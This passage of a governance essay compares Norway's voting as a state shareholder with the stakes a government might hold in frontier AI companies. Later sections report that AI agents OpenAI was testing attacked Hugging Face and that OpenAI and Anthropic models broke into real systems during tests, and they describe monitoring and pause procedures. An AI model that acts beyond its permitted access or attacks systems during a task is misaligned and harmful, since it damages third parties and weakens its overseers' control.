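A vote alone gives the board little information about the owner's reasons, so the state sometimes adds an explanation of vote, a short statement that it normally asks the meeting to record in the minutes. The state does this when voting for proposals as well as against them. The practice is older than the 2022 white paper. The minutes of Mesta's 2018 meeting (Mesta, 2020) show that the state approved the road maintenance company's accounts and dividend and added a statement about its commercial goals. In 2021 the ministry complained in the minutes of Hydro, an aluminium company, that its pay guidelines contained too few measurable targets for bonuses.

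Under the principles in the 2022 white paper, the state also publishes how it votes unless it has a particular reason not to, such as harm to the company. The culture ministry's page *Protokoller* links to minutes from nine wholly owned companies, going back to January 2023. Because the state is the only shareholder in these companies, the minutes show exactly how it voted. A listed company's published voting results give only totals, so an outsider may need the state's own statement.

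The state's vote can sometimes be worked out from the totals. Other shareholders put seven proposals to Equinor's 2026 meeting, including one asking it to disclose a strategy for falling oil and gas demand. More than two billion votes went against each proposal. The other shareholders had only about 440 million votes between them, so the state must have opposed all seven. The proposal on falling demand got 4.36 percent of all votes cast, but about 21 percent of those cast by shareholders other than the state.

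The minutes give no reason for the state's votes, but its reluctance to decide matters that belong to the board would explain them. A government with a majority in an AI company would likewise decide whether any proposal from other investors passed, such as a request for a report on the dangers of the company's models. If it were as cautious as Norway, it might vote down requests that it privately supported.

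### The limit on bonuses

Executive pay is the best test of what voting achieves, because the state has published numerical guidelines and listed companies must disclose what their managers earn. Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Statens retningslinjer for lederlønn i selskaper med direkte statlig eierandel* (2022), the state's pay guidelines of 12 December, capped bonuses at 25 percent of base pay. In listed companies, bonuses and share schemes together should not exceed 55 percent. Pay should be competitive without leading the market, and a smaller bonus should not automatically mean a higher base salary. The state said it would in principle vote against schemes that conflicted with the guidelines, but might accept a departure if the board gave a good enough reason.

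The state's wishes on executive pay were not legally binding. In Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortingets kontroll- og konstitusjonskomite om lederlønningene* (2024), a reply to parliament's control committee, the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, called them expectations, "not demands or orders". The guidelines that bind a board are those it drafts and the company's general meeting approves.

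Several chairs of listed companies asked for more time almost at once. They told Myrseth's predecessor, Jan Christian Vestre, on 5 December 2022 that they could not change their bonus schemes before the 2023 meetings, because bonuses were part of people's employment terms and other shareholders might disagree with the state. Vestre gave the boards until 1 January 2024, although the state said in its published guidelines that companies should reflect them in their pay reports for 2023. At Telenor's shareholders' meeting on 10 May 2023, the state voted for the item on pay. It recorded that it looked forward to reading about the detailed bonus criteria in the next report, according to Inside Telecom's *Staten kommenterer bonusordningen i Telenor*.

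### The 2024 dispute

The disagreement became public in the spring of 2024. *Minister fails to curb executive pay*, published by newsinenglish.no, described boards that had ignored the guidelines or found ways around them. Eivind Reiten, who chaired Kongsberg, refused to cut bonuses from 50 to 25 percent of base pay, saying the cut would hurt the company's ability to attract top managers. Equinor and Telenor cut bonuses but raised base pay to compensate. An official of LO, the largest union confederation, called executive pay "perverse". Equinor's chief executive had earned NOK 20.7 million in 2023, 5.6 percent more than the year before, while the average Norwegian earned about NOK 685,000. That rise helps explain the anger, but it came before the new bonus limit took effect, so it isn't evidence of whether the limit worked.

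The state voted for the 2023 pay reports of Equinor, Telenor and Kongsberg anyway. When the control committee asked why, Myrseth answered that a pay report covers the previous year and that the state compares it with the company's own guidelines for that year. Those guidelines still allowed bonuses of 50 percent in several listed companies. The increases in base pay at Equinor and Telenor began in 2024, so they did not affect the 2023 reports.

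Her reasoning was consistent, but it leaves the yearly vote with very little force. By that reasoning, the state can object when a board breaks the company's own guidelines, but has no grounds to vote against a board that follows guidelines the state dislikes. It would have to object in the vote on the guidelines themselves, which a company may hold as rarely as once every four years.

The ministry relied mostly on talking to companies. It held 85 meetings and calls about executive pay with 21 companies in 2023, and about 40 more in the first half of 2024. When the committee asked to see the correspondence, Myrseth replied that the owner dialogue was confidential. The public can therefore see little of the state's position on a particular company beyond the recorded explanations.

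### Kongsberg in 2025

At the annual meeting on 7 May 2025, Kongsberg's board proposed new pay guidelines that lowered the maximum bonus to 25 percent for new members of top management but kept it at 50 percent for existing members. The state could have defeated the proposal by itself, but voted for it. In its explanation of vote, it called the change for new members "constructive" and said it expected the board to change existing members' bonuses too, as far as the board was free to do so.

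In a letter to the committee two weeks later, Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Svar på ytterligere spørsmål fra Stortingets kontroll- og konstitusjonskomité* (2025), Myrseth acknowledged that the scheme departed from the state's expectations. The board had told the ministry that keeping the old terms was critical to retaining its managers during a period of extraordinary growth. The state supported the board in every pay vote that her two letters describe. When the committee asked what the state was doing about companies that had not complied, she pointed to its votes and explanations at Kongsberg, Akastor and Hydro, but did not say how it had voted at Akastor or Hydro. Hydro's *Minutes from the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) show that shareholders adopted every board proposal on 9 May 2025, so if the state voted its 34 percent against any of them, it was outvoted.

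### What happened to pay

By May 2025, eight of the twelve companies in the minister's portfolio that had allowed bonuses above 25 percent had lowered them to that limit for all their executives. Five of the eight were making up for some or all of the loss in other ways. The table covers the listed companies.

| Company | State's share | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| Equinor | 67% | Cut the limit to 25% and raised base pay to offset it |
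| Telenor | 53.97% | Cut the limit to 25% and raised base pay by 10.1–12.2% |
| Kongsberg Gruppen | 50.004% | Cut the limit to 25% for new executives only |
| Yara International | 36.21% | Cut the limit to 25% and raised base pay by 12.2–14.7% |
| Norsk Hydro | 34.26% | Cut the limit to 25% for new executives only |
| DNB Bank | 34% | Cut the limit to 20% and turned part of the bonus into shares |
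| Akastor | 12.08% | Changed nothing |

The size of the state's holding does not explain the pattern well, and a determined chair probably mattered more. Yara and DNB, where the state owns about a third, went further than Kongsberg, where it owns a majority.

An executive with a base salary of 100 and a bonus of up to 50 could earn between 100 and 150. If the board raises the base by 12.2 percent and limits the bonus to a quarter of the new base, the range becomes 112 to 140. The maximum has fallen by about 6 percent, but guaranteed pay has risen by 12 percent. Telenor and Equinor based their increases on the average bonuses of the previous five years, so that expected pay stayed about the same.

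The change may have mattered even less than this suggests, because the bonuses were fairly dependable. Riksrevisjonen, the Auditor General's office, found that in 13 of 21 companies with bonus schemes, executives had earned a bonus or shares every year. The lower limit has had little effect on total pay, and executives' base salaries have risen faster than other employees' pay over time. The state got a limit it could check, but boards protected what their managers received. Similarly, if a government asked an AI company to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, the company could meet the target by defining safety research more broadly.

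At Equinor, the strongest opposition has come from shareholders other than the state. The company's 2025 pay report won 90.37 percent of the votes in May 2026, but the state cast about 1.71 billion of the 1.93 billion votes in favour. The other shareholders were almost evenly split, with about 49 percent of their votes against. The minutes do not record their reasons, which may have had nothing to do with the state's guidelines.

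### Fortum's emergency loan

Finland got limits on executive pay much faster, by lending money. Fortum, a majority state-owned energy company, needed cash in 2022 in case electricity prices rose sharply, because companies that trade power on the Nasdaq exchange have to deposit collateral that grows with the price. On 6 September it agreed a loan facility of up to EUR 2.35 billion with the state, through the state's holding company Solidium.

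The loan terms were harsh. According to Fortum (2022), borrowing the whole amount for the full period would cost 14.2 percent a year, including fees. If Fortum drew any of the money, it also had to give Solidium up to 8.97 million new shares, equal to one percent of the company, free of charge. This would raise the state's holding from about 50.8 to 51.26 percent and dilute the other shareholders. Solidium said the agreement also restricted management pay and required Fortum to draw the first instalment by 30 September.

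The free shares needed approval from an extraordinary general meeting, by two thirds of the votes and shares present. The state could pass the issue alone only if attendance was about 76 percent or lower. But the loan agreement required this approval only after Fortum had drawn the money. Fortum drew the minimum, EUR 350 million, on 26 September and called the meeting the same day. Its shareholders approved the issue on 23 November, more than eight weeks later.

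By then the other shareholders could refuse only by putting their own company in breach of the loan, so they had almost no bargaining power even though their consent was legally necessary. The state did not have to win a vote on the pay restrictions because they came from the loan agreement.

### When a vote changes what a company does

The state had enough votes at Kongsberg to reject the new pay guidelines, but little to gain by doing so. Under the EU directive that Norway's pay rules follow, a company whose shareholders reject new guidelines keeps paying under the old ones and brings a revised proposal to the next meeting. Kongsberg's old guidelines allowed a 50 percent bonus for everyone, so rejection would probably have left the state further from its goal for at least a year. It might still have been worthwhile as a warning, because a board that departs from the state's guidelines and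 wins its vote anyway has less reason to give way next time, as do other boards that see this happen.

Refusing a company new capital is different because it leaves the company without the money, so the board must make a better offer or find another source. A shareholder who can block a share issue can therefore ask for something in return, provided it asks before the company has committed itself. Fortum's private shareholders got their vote only after Fortum had committed itself.

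The state's best results on pay came before the meetings, when boards lowered the bonus limit because a large owner had published its own figure and might vote against a higher one. That pressure depends on the state sometimes casting such a vote. Myrseth did tell the committee that a board's handling of pay was one of many things the state considered when it assessed the directors.

A state would have more chances to bargain with AI companies that keep raising money for computing power than with a mature oil company that returns cash to its shareholders. But a threat to vote down a funding round works only if the state is willing to let the company run short of money. The board would know that a government that bought its shares to keep the country from falling behind in AI might find that hard to do.

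## What votes a state would have in today's frontier AI companies

A Norwegian minister's votes matter because the general meeting elects the board and can overrule it. At the American companies that train frontier models, the shareholders' meeting has less power, and ordinary shareholders often do not choose most of the directors. A government's voting power would therefore depend on which shares it received, and the 2026 proposals differ sharply on that.

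### The stake OpenAI considered giving

On 2 July 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking by the autumn, it would be worth $70 billion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* recounted in November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund.

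The reports describe a way of sharing profits and barely mention votes. Chivers noted that Altman's idea of public equity did not include the board positions that some politicians wanted. The nearest precedent is the US government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it has held since August 2025. The government has no board seat and has promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A government that accepted similar terms at OpenAI would be more passive than Norway, which stays off boards but decides for itself how to vote.

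### Half of every class of shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a much larger public stake, with voting rights. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half the company. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion.

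*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning policy institute, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the fund. This would halve every existing investor's percentage. The company would also owe the fund one new share for each share it issued later, including shares paid to employees, so funding rounds would never reduce the fund's percentage. The Norwegian state, by contrast, needs parliament's consent to take part in a funding round.

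Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate them from lists that the leaders of the two houses of Congress draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In Norway, the minister who votes the shares answers to parliament for the vote. Under the bill, no cabinet member would directly control the votes, although the commission would have to publish them at least every quarter.

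Early reports differed on board seats. Fortune (2026) mentioned board representation in early June, and The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* described "equal board representation" at each company. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does not mention board seats. The bill itself sets no number, but it requires the commission to use its votes to put its representatives on each board in "the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect".

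This is close to the opposite of the Norwegian model. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. A Norwegian director owes loyalty to the company, regardless of who elected them. The bill leaves unclear whether the representatives could be government employees. It bars commissioners from sitting on the boards but also requires a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" has done, which looks like a drafting mistake.

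The American Action Forum also objects that representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. American antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate rivals, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. This objection is serious for a fund with half the votes in every company, but it would be much weaker against a government with five percent of each company and no directors.

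### What has happened since July

Neither proposal has got far. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), showed no further action by mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had already said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

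In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The proposal would use regulation to give officials the veto power that the June bill sought through shares.

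The Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale* reported. That improves the prospects for ideas like these, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce the June bill in 2027, and President Trump could veto it.

*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump answered "I might" when TIME magazine asked him about the two companies. CoinGape repeated a July Reuters report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not discussed a stake with the administration. In late November, Mint still described the five percent stake in OpenAI only as something Altman had discussed.

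A government can also influence a company without owning any of it. The same Mint article reports that, less than two weeks after removing Jensen Huang as chief executive, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia had just reinstated him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. The US government held no stake in Nvidia, though Trump told a reporter that it was "probably not too late" to take one.

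### What shareholders can do in Delaware

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the statute or the company's charter (its articles of association) says otherwise. Unlike a Norwegian general meeting, shareholders in Delaware generally may not instruct the board on individual matters, even with a large majority. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have made the software company CA repay some shareholders' costs in contested board elections, because it could have forced the directors to breach their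 duties. Shareholder proposals about business decisions are therefore usually requests, which the board may decline.

Calling a meeting is harder too. In a Norwegian public company, shareholders with five percent of the share capital can force one. Under Delaware law, only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws give others that right. A shareholder without that right has to wait for the annual meeting. If the company doesn't hold one, the shareholder can normally ask a court to order it 13 months after the last one.

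Shareholders also cannot change the charter unless the board proposes the change first. They cannot set the dividend, or even cut it as Norwegian shareholders can, because the directors decide it. This is a problem for Sanders, whose fund is meant to pay out five percent of its value each year. He told reporters that the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Even with half the votes, the fund could not order a company to pay a dividend and would have to elect directors willing to pay one.

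A state holding five percent would have a useful right to inspect certain company records. Any shareholder with a proper purpose has this right, although since 2025 Delaware has largely limited it to formal records such as minutes and board papers. A government worried that an accident might destroy the value of its shares could probably show a proper purpose.

The other right applies only to public benefit corporations. Holders of two percent of the shares, or of $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose. The state would rarely win, because a court accepts the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it and chose something a sensible person could approve. But the possibility of a lawsuit gives directors a reason to record how they weighed the risks to the public. The state could use both rights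 without a board seat.

### Five percent and exactly half

The table shows what a state could do with each of the two proposed holdings in a Delaware company with one class of shares and no special rules in its charter or bylaws.

| Decision | What it takes | Holder of 5% | Holder of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect directors | More votes than rival candidates | Needs many allies | Wins every seat unless all the other shares back the same rivals |
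| Remove directors | More than half of all shares | Needs many allies | Needs one more share |
| Pass a shareholder resolution | More than half of the shares at the meeting | Needs many allies | Wins if any other share is absent |
| Change the charter or merge | A board proposal, then more than half of all shares | Cannot block alone | Can block, but not approve alone |
| Hold a valid meeting | More than half of all shares present | Cannot prevent it | Can prevent it by staying away |
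| Call a special meeting | Permission in the charter or bylaws | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

A fund that held exactly half the shares of a listed company would cast more than half the votes, because some shareholders always miss the meeting. If 80 percent of the shares were represented, the fund would cast 62.5 percent of the votes and could elect the whole board. Since the bill requires the commission to elect as many representatives as it can, "equal board representation" may understate what the fund would get.

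If every shareholder of a private company attended the meeting, the two halves of the vote could tie. Directors of Delaware companies normally stay until someone replaces them, so a tied election would leave the old board in office. If the deadlock lasted, a shareholder could ask a court to appoint a custodian.

The deadlock could end if the company bought back a single share from another investor, because the fund would then hold more than half of the remaining shares. The bill does not require the fund to reduce its holding when this happens, so boards that feared the commission would have a strong reason to stop buying back shares.

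### OpenAI's foundation

Few frontier AI companies resemble the company in the table. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company when the restructuring took effect. Microsoft owned about 27 percent, but its shares did not entitle it to elect a director. If the US government received five percent in ordinary shares, it would have no vote on who sat on the board, and buying more shares would not change that.

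Delaware's attorney general obtained more than this without owning any shares. The office oversees charities registered in the state, and OpenAI's restructuring could not easily go ahead over its objection. One term it secured lets a safety committee of the foundation's board require the company to hold back a model. A state whose approval a company needs may get better terms than one that is only offered a stake.

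The Sanders bill would give the fund half of each class of shares and override any charter provision that limits issuing new shares. Read literally, it would give the fund half of the special voting shares through which the foundation appoints directors. The fund and the foundation would then have to agree on any change to the board.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the company's board had seven seats in early October 2026. Common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elected the other four, but one of those seats was empty. The trust had therefore chosen half of the sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

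Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October to list its shares, describes five classes of stock that will exist once the offering is complete.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
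| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. All the Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A government with five percent of Class A would have about 2.5 percent of these votes, and one with half of Class A about 25 percent. Even a government that bought every Class A share would lose whenever the founders voted together against it. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options.

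The trust is closer than any shareholder to the position of a Norwegian ministry. It influences the company by choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. It does not run the business, and it cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The share that lets the trust choose directors has no claim on the company's profits, while a holder of Class A shares worth billions of dollars would choose none of those directors.

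The trust's position may be less secure than it appears. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. loops writes that the trust's agreement is not public, and assumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

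Anthropic's nominating committee would also frustrate a state that follows the Norwegian model, because a government without a board seat could not join it. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of board seats, so the committee does not have to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee.

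Once the founders' special share lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors of a board like this only for cause, such as serious misconduct, whereas the Norwegian state can replace directors it has lost confidence in.

The Sanders bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class T share and a second Class F share to the fund and to double its other share classes. The fund would then hold half of the founders' 50.1 percent and half of the public's 49.9 percent, or exactly half of the general votes. It would also hold one of the two votes that elect the trust's majority of the board, so a public commission would be deadlocked with a trust created to protect the public.

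### Meta's founder

Meta has a simpler arrangement, common among technology companies. Its publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all of Class B, which gives him about 60 percent of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares.

| Company | Who decides board elections | Votes from 5% of the ordinary shares | Votes from 50% of the ordinary shares |
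|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, for every seat | None | None |
| Anthropic, after listing | The trust for a majority, the founders for the rest | About 2.5%, for the founders' seats only | About 25%, for the founders' seats only |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 2% | About 20% |

The last two columns cover only the election of directors. At Meta a government would at least vote in every board election, and a large protest vote can embarrass a founder. But the state could never outvote Zuckerberg, so he could safely ignore its explanation of its vote.

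Meta would be a harder case under the Sanders bill because most of its revenue comes from advertising. It would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else. The fund would take half of the separated company and share the votes equally with the holders of the other half, probably including Zuckerberg.

### A state shareholder in Gefion

Denmark has a small stake in a different kind of AI company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which owns the Gefion supercomputer and rents computing time to researchers and businesses. Gefion opened in October 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, put in about DKK 600 million. The Export and Investment Fund of Denmark, a state body, contributed about DKK 100 million for a stake of roughly 15 percent.

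The state has little voting power here either. Changing a Danish company's articles normally takes two thirds of the votes, so the fund cannot block a change that the foundation wants. It could put its own nominee on the board only by agreement with the foundation. It can, however, demand an extraordinary general meeting, because Danish law gives that right to owners of five percent of a public limited company. A five percent holder in Delaware may not have this right.

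The fund's weak position probably matters less at Gefion than it would at OpenAI. The centre provides computing power and does not train frontier models, so the Danish state's main interest is in who can use the machine and at what price. The state can secure both by contract, as a customer or funder.

### A share made for the purpose

Anthropic's Class T stock shows how a government could get significant voting power without buying half a company. Delaware law lets a company's charter create a class of stock with almost any voting rights. A single share could give the government the right to elect one or two directors, who need not be officials, or to veto sales of the company's most advanced models or changes to its public purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese government investments in AI companies often come with some decision-making rights.

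The same result is possible by contract. Since 2024, Delaware has expressly allowed a company to agree with a shareholder that named decisions need that shareholder's approval. A contract is quicker than a charter change because it does not need a shareholder vote, but the government would have to sue if the company broke it, and by then the company might already have released the model.

Either way, the government would have to bargain with whoever controls the company, which is above all the foundation at OpenAI, and the founders and the trust at Anthropic. Buying shares on the stock exchange would not pressure any of them to agree. OpenAI's idea of giving away five percent offers a better opening, because the government could ask for a smaller stake and one special share instead. This would be easier to agree on before OpenAI lists its shares.

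## What control over a frontier AI company the state gives up

A government that obtained a special share in an AI company and followed Norway's practice would use the share to elect capable outsiders to the board. It would influence who runs the company but take no part in their week-to-week decisions. How much control the government gives up depends on the decision, because some reach the board months in advance and others never reach it.

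### Six decisions

The table covers the decisions that matter most to a government worried about dangerous models. It assumes Norwegian rules, under which shareholders can instruct the board. In Delaware, a shareholder resolution on any of these matters would normally be only a request. A board observer may attend board meetings and read the papers but has no vote.

| Decision | Who normally decides | What a general meeting could do | What a director or observer would add |
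|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Managers, within a budget the board approves | Instruct the board, or refuse new capital that the run depends on | Both see the plan early; a director can vote against the budget |
| Releasing a model | Managers, under the company's own safety rules | Instruct the board, usually too late | Both see the test results, if managers bring them to the board |
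| Protecting model weights | Security staff | Very little without helping thieves | Both can ask for an outside audit and read it |
| Sharing out computing power | Managers, within the budget | Instruct the board to set some aside for safety | Both can compare the plan with what the company really used |
| Answering an incident | Staff on duty, then managers | Seek an investigation or replace directors afterwards | Both hear the managers' account early |
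| Pausing | Managers, or the board if the pause is long | Instruct the board to begin or extend a pause | Both can press for a pause; a director can vote for one |

An owner is best placed to influence large training runs, because they cost so much that managers have to plan them well ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs. An owner would have had time to form an opinion before the large run went ahead. The Norwegian Government also accepts that a board may have good reasons to put a matter of great strategic importance to the general meeting, and the state will then vote unless the matter properly belongs to the board.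 An AI company with private investors would seldom call such a vote, for fear of revealing its plans to rivals.

A company can decide to release a model much faster, and it writes the rules for that decision. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts its own models by how dangerous their abilities are. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, which requires stronger safeguards before release. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for weeks, so the short gap does not mean it hurried. But a shareholder who waited for the formal finding had too little time to act before the release.

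Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Security staff work daily to protect them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype and ended its researchers' access to it. Shareholders could hardly discuss such precautions at a general meeting without also informing potential thieves.

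Computing power is easier to measure, but a budget can hide how it is used. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models took about 20 percent more computing power than the monitored work alone. Managers could count this monitoring towards a safety target. A director might notice this in the detailed figures, but a minister who saw only the total would not.

Incidents move too quickly for owners or directors to handle. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A board could not meet in that time, and a sensible owner would not want staff to wait for it.

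A longer pause leaves time for argument, and well-informed people can disagree about whether one is needed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI stopped some of its training. In mid-August Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Shareholders voting on a pause at either company would have had to rely largely on what the managers told them.

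### July to September 2026, by date

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating on 19 July and discovered its link to the attack on 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

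When a shareholder in a Norwegian listed company demands a general meeting, the law requires the board to hold it 21 to 30 days later. The table compares that timeline with the events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When a meeting demanded that day would take place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 1–10 August |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 6–15 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 10–19 August |
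| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 11–20 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 28 August – 6 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 8–17 September |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 22 September – 1 October |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 24 September – 3 October |

A state that learned of OpenAI's part in the attack when the public did, on 21 July, could not have attended a shareholders' meeting before 11 August. By then OpenAI had made most of the decisions the state might have wanted to influence. It had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, and then allowed some of that work to resume under tighter controls. It had also locked away the prototype and brought in outside reviewers.

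The two-week pause also came too early. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had already happened, so it must have begun by about 4 August, a week before the earliest possible meeting.

The agenda would also have been out of date, since the meeting could normally decide only matters named in the demand. The notice for a meeting on 11 August would have gone out on 21 July and dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August, after reaching a conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Shareholders could have asked about Astra at the meeting but could not have voted on it.

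A state that reacted to the 7 August warning had slightly better prospects. If the board had sent the notice at once, the meeting could have taken place on 28 August, six days before the release. If the board had used all the time the law allows, the meeting would have fallen on 6 September, three days after the release and too late to affect it.

This calendar overstates the shareholders' power, because a holder of five percent of a Delaware company may have no right to call a meeting. In an unlisted Norwegian company, the earliest date would have been 28 July, but the board could still have waited up to a month.

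The general meeting might still have been useful for deciding whether to resume the run that OpenAI was holding back, since that decision was still open four weeks after the company traced the attack. Shareholders could have voted on what the company must prove before resuming, which is closer to the kind of general rule an owner can reasonably set.

### What a seat would have added

The events of that summer suggest that a board seat brings less control than people who want the government on the board often assume. A government director could not have warned anyone during the attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. The director might have learned this on 20 July, one day before the public.

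The director would have learned more in the following weeks. On 21 July OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effect. But that committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and directors of the company do not automatically sit on it. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, an online reference page, lists Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair in October 2025 and as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If that is still so, the person with the most authority over safety has less formal power on the company's board than any director, yet his committee can make the company hold back a model. A government bargaining with OpenAI might do better to ask for a seat on the committee than on the company's board.

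A director's vote matters only when the other directors are divided. Suppose a government director proposes a pause at a company whose managers think their safeguards are good enough. The managers would have the test results, the engineers and probably most of the board on their side. The director could make them explain their decision and record an objection in the minutes, which may have some effect on people who face personal liability, but the company would still carry on.

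Confidentiality would have mattered little to the government in the case of Astra, since OpenAI published its doubts within a day. It would have mattered more for the prototype involved in the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. A director might have seen the prototype in a budget or a research plan long before July. A government would want to know about it, but the director would normally have to keep it from the minister.

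Observers have an advantage over directors here because they usually do not owe the company a director's duties, so the agreement that admits them can state which officials may hear what they learn. But they have no vote, and companies commonly ask them to leave while the board takes legal advice. After a serious incident, the board would probably spend much of its time taking such advice.

### What Washington obtained without shares

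In June 2026 the US government changed how two companies released their most advanced models, although it owned no part of either. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on testing new models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, the order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners.

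Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order under the export control laws on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

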